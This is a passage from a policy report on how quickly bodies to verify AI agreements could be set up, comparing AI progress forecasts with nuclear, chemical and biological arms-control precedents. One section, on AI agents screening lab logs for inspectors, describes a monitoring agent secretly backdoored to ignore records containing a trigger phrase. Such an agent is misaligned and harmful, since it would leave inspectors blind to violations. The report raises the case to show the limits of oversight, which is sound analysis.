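Equal proportional gains in time horizon may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time it takes a person. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. But models had passed the easy stretch by early 2025, and horizons have kept doubling quickly since.

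Errors in any single time horizon matter less than their size suggests. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two each way, which is one doubling, or 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10%, there would be between 13 and 16 doublings in 53 months.

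A change of pace would matter much more. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, they would double fewer than eight times in 53 months instead of almost fifteen. The pace is also hard to judge from month to month. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

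### Whether any of these bodies would arrive in time

The most alarming recent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would choose a research staff made up only of AIs over the best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

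If governments made a political decision in January 2027, a body set up as fast as the missile inspectorate would start work in August 2027, and one set up as fast as the British institute would start in November. With a 24-month lag, the first inspection would come in January 2029, after every date those methods give. At the OPCW's pace it would come in mid-2031, and at the IAEA's in about 2035.

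The forecast depends heavily on one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast in which such a pace had less than a 4% chance, even under their most aggressive model.

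Outsiders can't examine the best evidence on how soon verification will be needed, which is held by a company that the verifiers would have to check. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions affected them, which is a useful protection.

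*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the usual extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. It compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. An extrapolation based on METR's chart put the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time at 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes.

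If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a 133-fold gap would be about seven doublings, which would give a verification body about 25 more months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures and may be ahead of other developers.

METR's tests of judgement are consistent with Naam's argument. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts the fastest timelines, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Still, newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work in a year. Designing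 evaluations is also part of a verifier's job, so for now AI can't make up for a shortage of people who do it well.

The relevant measure of AI progress depends on the danger. It is easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer, so hacking resembles the checkable tasks on which models improve fastest. Verifiers concerned with cyberattacks should probably plan around the pace METR measures. Choosing a research direction is much harder to score, so rules on AI that automates AI research may be right to assume a slower pace.

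### Finding the people

Money can shorten some of these steps, but it has not done much to speed up hiring. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, senior engineers on frontier AI earn 4 to 37 times as much as IAEA and OPCW inspectors, depending on which ends of the two pay ranges are compared. They give no source for the pay figures, so the ratio is rough. They also point out that arms control agencies recruit from fields with few private employers. An AI inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

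In August 2026 METR was offering up to $503,000 a year, nearly four times the top of the inspectors' range, and still could not find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that METR could raise the money it needed and that talent was the limit. METR had 35 staff, though its $71 million of commitments would pay 141 people for a year at the top salary.

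METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that it skips some models because its capacity is limited. Earlier in 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A licensed verifier with a legal duty to evaluate important models could not skip these three.

Universities might train more people, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are hiring their professors and students too. Some people, including Frazier, do turn the companies down, and METR and the British institute have attracted strong researchers. That may be enough to staff one or two small bodies, but probably not to supply the 360 company inspectors in the middle estimate for a US-China deal, ten times METR's staff.

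The setup time would depend on what the agency had to verify. The OPCW was able to start training its inspectors just months before their first visit because chemists and weapons specialists already existed. An agency that only counted chips could probably train datacentre technicians on a similar schedule. One that had to judge whether a model was deceiving its testers would more likely need a year or two to build a team, and could lose staff to AI companies at any time.

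### How far nuclear and chemical precedents apply

The table's ten cases are a small sample, included because they are well known. Governments have also planned verification bodies that they never built. The atomic authority Bernard Baruch proposed was never created. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspectorate, and Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it feared exposing companies' secrets. Defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to that treaty.

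Adding those two failures to the ten lags raises the median from about 11 months to between 24 and 33, depending on when the EU AI Office carries out its first test. Dropping the Syrian mission, which used an existing agency's staff, would raise it further. The median depends too much on which cases are included to support a precise estimate.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors also had an easier question. They usually asked whether a substance was present, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI inspectors would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. The IAEA can use the same threshold of 8 kg of plutonium for decades, but an AI threshold goes out of date, as a test of hacking ability does once every model passes it. The methods step in the lag formula ends, but an AI verification body would have to repeat it for as long as the body existed, so it would need permanent researchers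 as well as inspectors.

Inspectors who arrive late can also do less about AI than about nuclear material. Iraq's declared uranium was still there for inspectors to count in 1991. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons (2026), *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). An inspector who arrives a year after a company publishes a model's weights cannot get them back.

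AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy based on the nuclear comparison conceptually flawed, because AI is a general-purpose technology. That difference affects how long an AI verification body would take to gain authority, as well as the methods it would use. The IAEA's early agreements covered a few dozen reactors, whereas rules on AI could affect almost every large business, so more people would have reason to resist them.

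Some critics of the nuclear analogy still find the nuclear record useful on verification. Panda and James McKeon say verification is one area where the "otherwise troubled" analogy offers guidance, since good technical work on AI may also fail to produce agreements and lasting institutions. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about access, leaks and tolerable uncertainty, even if a race for AI gives states less reason to accept parity.

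Daley's example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a figure from the seismologists, and they never agreed. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspections.

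Governments argued over who could enter, who would pay and whose nationals would serve, and most of these disputes had little to do with plutonium. Similar disputes could delay an AI treaty whatever its inspectors had to count, which is the best reply to the objection about materials. The nuclear and chemical records are therefore a fair guide to how long it takes to establish authority and access. They are a poor guide to how long AI methods would take to develop, and hiring would probably take longer for AI than it did for the nuclear and chemical bodies.

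Daley also gives a reason to think the formula itself is too optimistic. It treats the steps as separate, but improving one can make another harder. A better monitoring device gives more assurance but may also reveal more of a company's secrets, so the host government may take longer to allow it. The dispute over the missile scanner at Votkinsk was a small example.

### A range for AI

These estimates are judgements based on the table and on the ways AI differs. Each covers the time from the political decision, which for a treaty means its signature.

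| Body | Likely lag | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| National testers without legal powers | 10 to 12 months | The British and American institutes did this |
| Auditors or verifiers with legal powers, in one country | 2 to 4 years | Legislation comes first, then licensing and hiring |
| American and Chinese inspectors who count chips | 7 months to 2 years | Two parties and ready methods, but foreign inspectors need new law |
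| The same inspectors checking what chips computed | 5 years or more | Methods do not exist yet |
| Worldwide agency | 4½ to 9 years, with no upper limit | The OPCW and IAEA, with the test-ban organisation as a warning |

The EU AI Office took 32 months to get its authority, and the PCAOB took ten months to begin work after getting its own. Adding these gives three and a half years for verifiers with legal powers. A country acting alone should be faster than the EU, but the FRONTIER Act's first IVO report could still come about two years after the Act passes. The low end of the range would therefore require Congress to move quickly, as it did after Enron, and companies to hire verifiers early.

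LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first. Setup times support that order, because a national body can start sooner and would give a later treaty some experienced inspectors. A rival country might still not trust the national body.

Setting up chip counters would take at least seven months. It would more likely take a year or longer, because a US-China treaty signed in a hurry would lack the decades of negotiation and the ready-made lists of sites that the missile treaty had.

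A worldwide agency could in theory be set up faster than the OPCW if it prepared just as thoroughly and its members ratified sooner. But slow ratification took up about half of the four years needed to set up the OPCW, and there is no evidence in the record that governments would ratify an AI treaty faster without a serious scare.

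## Ways to shorten the lag or manage without the body

Governments that cannot wait years for a verifier can do some of the setup before they agree on a rule, or choose a rule that needs less checking. Each option saves time on legal authority, hiring, methods or access, but each has drawbacks.

| Option | Step it shortens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research and pilots before any agreement | Methods, some hiring | Money, if no agreement follows |
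| A wider mandate for an existing body | Hiring | Independence or expertise the body may lack |
| AI systems that read records for inspectors | Hiring | Doubt about the AI reader |
| A rule limited to what states can already check | Methods, access | Freedom to do whatever they can't check |
| A rule with no checker | All four | Confidence that others comply |
| Threats of sabotage | Authority, access | Stability |

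### Research and pilots before any agreement

In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support work on pacing tools (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a slowdown yet, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* concludes that each company or country would need a way to verify that the others had slowed down too, since none wants to slow down alone.

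Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two verification pilots already under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips and building a system to rerun some of the rack's work as a check. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the system. The red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These are the firms' own descriptions, and they don't name the government. The firms also say they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. Researchers can therefore finish only part of the methods before someone drafts a rule.

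Verification may need little hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can exactly reproduce the outputs of a model running on most Nvidia setups if the operator records a few details of each job. By checking random samples, the verifier would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors to catch an operator who misreports a fixed percentage of the work, however large the datacentre. Finding a forbidden job of fixed size would take more samples in a larger datacentre, as it does when inspectors sample chips. The method covers running models but not training them. Another design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, but it is only a schematic.

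*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing this research could give evaders a guide. That risk seems worth accepting, since a rival government would not trust a secret method anyway.

Australia could host larger trials. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes a research programme designed jointly by the country's nuclear safeguards office and its AI Safety Institute. The office has expertise in verification and the institute tests AI, but neither has a mandate to verify AI. The programme could try out instruments in Australia's 160 datacentres, with the owners' consent. One candidate is power monitoring, since early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Australia has no leading AI company to favour, but China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

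Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an "expert verification exchange". Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for bringing experts together early. In *Innovating Verification*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes its two-year project with the American, British, Norwegian and Swedish governments and more than 40 specialists on new ways to check arms reductions. Related AI research also receives public money through ARIA, a British research funder, which has a £49.8 million programme on secure dealings between AI agents, though it is not aimed at treaties.

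Better methods could also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it makes most of its early progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and this helps less as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a secret project that starts later can use more of them. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

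A country with less time to respond to cheating needs more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it makes a pause impossible from the start. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and they leave out the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors. Still, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, which is longer than even the pause in Gan's example with cheaper monitoring. A pause that also limited chip production should last longer, because growth in computing power shortens it.

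Research cannot supply legal authority, which the test-ban organisation still lacks after decades of seismology.

### Existing bodies and AI readers

The OPCW's mission to Syria, the fastest start in the record, used inspectors already under contract. Britain could do something similar by giving its AI Security Institute the right to demand models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and recruiting strong staff on less than private-sector pay. But they think the way it operates is under threat, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A new law would take time, but the testers would be ready when it passed. This would do little for a US-China treaty, since each government would distrust the other's institute.

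AI systems could reduce the time needed to hire inspectors by reading records for them. Whole-Lab Inspection relies on this approach, and AI Frontiers argues that the records already exist, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents that searched these logs might sharply reduce the number of company inspectors needed for a US-China deal, which is 360 in the middle estimate.

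But the inspectors would need a reason to trust the agents. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (2026) considers the same problem for an agent that checks the AI running a mobile network. It recommends that the agent judge that AI against a fixed written specification, that engineers test the agent on cases with known answers, and that it be able to block decisions but not make them.

Only the known-answer tests would transfer easily. Telecoms engineers have detailed specifications, but nobody has written one that defines when AI research counts as autonomous. Inspectors could, however, plant fake violations in the logs. If an agent missed 5% of such violations, its chance of finding 60 in a row would be

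0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so an agent that found all 60 would very probably be missing fewer than 5%. The test would cover only the kinds of cheating that the inspectors had thought of, though. An agent whose maker had secretly trained it to ignore anything containing a certain phrase could pass every time.

Limiting the agent to raising alarms would not make it safe either. In the mobile network, a missed problem leaves things as they would have been without the agent. But inspectors with an AI reader would read less themselves, so they could miss problems they would otherwise have caught. They would have to keep reading a random sample by hand.

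### The test ban that needed no inspectors

In 1963 governments agreed to a limited nuclear test ban that they could verify with the checks they already had. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent five years trying to ban all nuclear tests, and had failed mainly because they could not agree on on-site inspections of tremors that might have been underground tests.

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the early American demand for 20 inspections a year came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose five of them were secret tests and inspectors visited 20 sites at random. The chance of visiting at least one test site would be

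1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 0.68

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 7, the American position by February 1963 | 31% |
| 3, the usual Soviet figure | 14% |

Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so the real chances of catching a violation would have been better. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five. The remaining gap should have been easy to close, but the Soviets had another reason to refuse. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

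A misunderstanding made matters worse late in 1962, when the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets understood two to four. Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy to accept an offer the Americans said they had never made. Soviet officials also liked the idea of unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", but Kennedy replied that two or three would be far too few.

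On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The American and British envoys had an alternative ready, a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space "without inspection", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after Khrushchev withdrew the offer. It relied on national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and seismic sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made better American monitoring a condition of their support.

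The Americans could move quickly partly because a small new agency had prepared the text. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, and within a year it had drafted the limited treaty. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby thinks the key decisions would probably have waited for a second Kennedy term if the agency had not existed. Goodby worked there and may overstate its role, but the dates are consistent with this account.

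The treaty ended Soviet, American and British tests in the air, and with them most of the radioactive fallout. It also made underground testing routine, and the arms race continued there. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere.

Daley describes a modest AI agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing in advance, and a joint secretariat would compare their reports with chip inventories. Neither country would have to stop anything, and each would get warning of the other's large runs. That warning is worth having if both expect to keep developing AI, but a country that expected a small lead to become a permanent monopoly would not join.

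MIRI's draft US-China agreement goes much further, but it too uses each side's own remote monitoring as a backstop. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, borrows language from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Such monitoring would detect less with AI, because a training run leaves no trace that drifts across borders as fallout does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. A limit on large training runs would also leave companies free to develop more efficient algorithms, much as the 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests.

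### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). It bans a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and although American officials suspected the truth, they had no right to inspect the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed the scale of the programme, and Boris Yeltsin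 acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

Members then tried to add the missing body by negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits. The talks lasted seven years, until the Bush administration rejected the protocol in 2001, according to Responsible Statecraft. Members did not agree to resume work on verification until 2022. They held no substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 the chair of the working group circulated a draft that included possible legally binding measures, according to CBW Events.

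In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can ...". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged the convention's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* found little substance in the plan after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. An AI system might spot unusual purchases or publications, but inspectors would still need the right to visit laboratories.

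The convention makes it shameful to admit to having biological weapons, and no government now does so openly. It has been much less useful for finding out who has them.

### Sabotage in place of inspection

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers could restrain each other without a treaty. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb datacentres.

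A country can threaten to disrupt a rival's AI development without an agreement or a right to inspect its sites. AI Frontiers treats this threat as a fallback in case the United States or China refuses or expels inspectors. Either country could restrict chip supplies, corrupt a rival's training data or attack its chips with malware like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

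Critics, including researchers at RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubted that governments would see a rival's breakthrough in time or that sabotage would do more than delay it. The doubt about timing is more serious, because spies would face the same verification problem as inspectors. A company could automate its research without visibly changing the outside of its datacentre, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A government that struck too late would achieve little, and a mistaken strike could start a war. Threats seem more useful for getting inspectors admitted, which the threat of air strikes achieved in Syria.

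### Which should come first

People who want the verifier before the rule reason roughly as follows:

1. A government that intends to cheat will happily sign a rule that nobody can check.
2. Honest governments will obey the rule and fall behind.
3. The public will think someone has solved the problem, so pressure for a better rule will fade.

An unverified rule could then be worse than none. During the test-ban talks, the Western powers similarly feared that a treaty without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

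The Soviet biological programme is the strongest evidence for the first step. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and so gave up little by signing the convention. The second step would matter much more in AI, where a country that paused alone would give up a lead that is valued highly in Gan's example and that a rival could erase in about a year. On the third step, a comprehensive test ban did not open for signature until 33 years after the limited one. The limited ban could be checked, though, so losing pressure for a fuller agreement seems to be a risk of any partial rule.

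People who want the rule first have their own argument:

1. Governments pay for inspectors only when a rule needs them.
2. Opponents of a rule can always demand more certainty than any inspector can offer.
3. The dangerous activity continues while everyone argues.

On this view, waiting for a verifier means never starting. The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 are the best case for it. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that a moratorium on testing held for nearly three years without agreed inspections, which gave negotiators time to settle a permanent ban. But the Americans produced data, which turned out to be wrong, suggesting that underground tests were harder to detect than scientists had thought. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect verification system, but conservative senators wanted an ironclad one. The moratorium collapsed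 in September 1961, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

Verification methods can be developed before there is a rule to enforce, but inspectors rarely get authority or access that early. The United States paid for seismic research long before it had a test ban to monitor, and firms such as Amodo are building AI verification tools now. By contrast, the IAEA got most of its work from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the OPCW did not train inspectors until its treaty was certain to take effect.

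The order in which rules take effect should therefore depend on what an honest party would lose if others cheated. It would lose little by reporting serious incidents or declaring its largest training runs, so those rules could start now, and a verification body could be built up around them. But a country that kept to a pause on frontier training while its rival cheated could lose its lead within about a year. Every treaty agency in the record except the American missile inspectorate took longer than that to make its first inspection.
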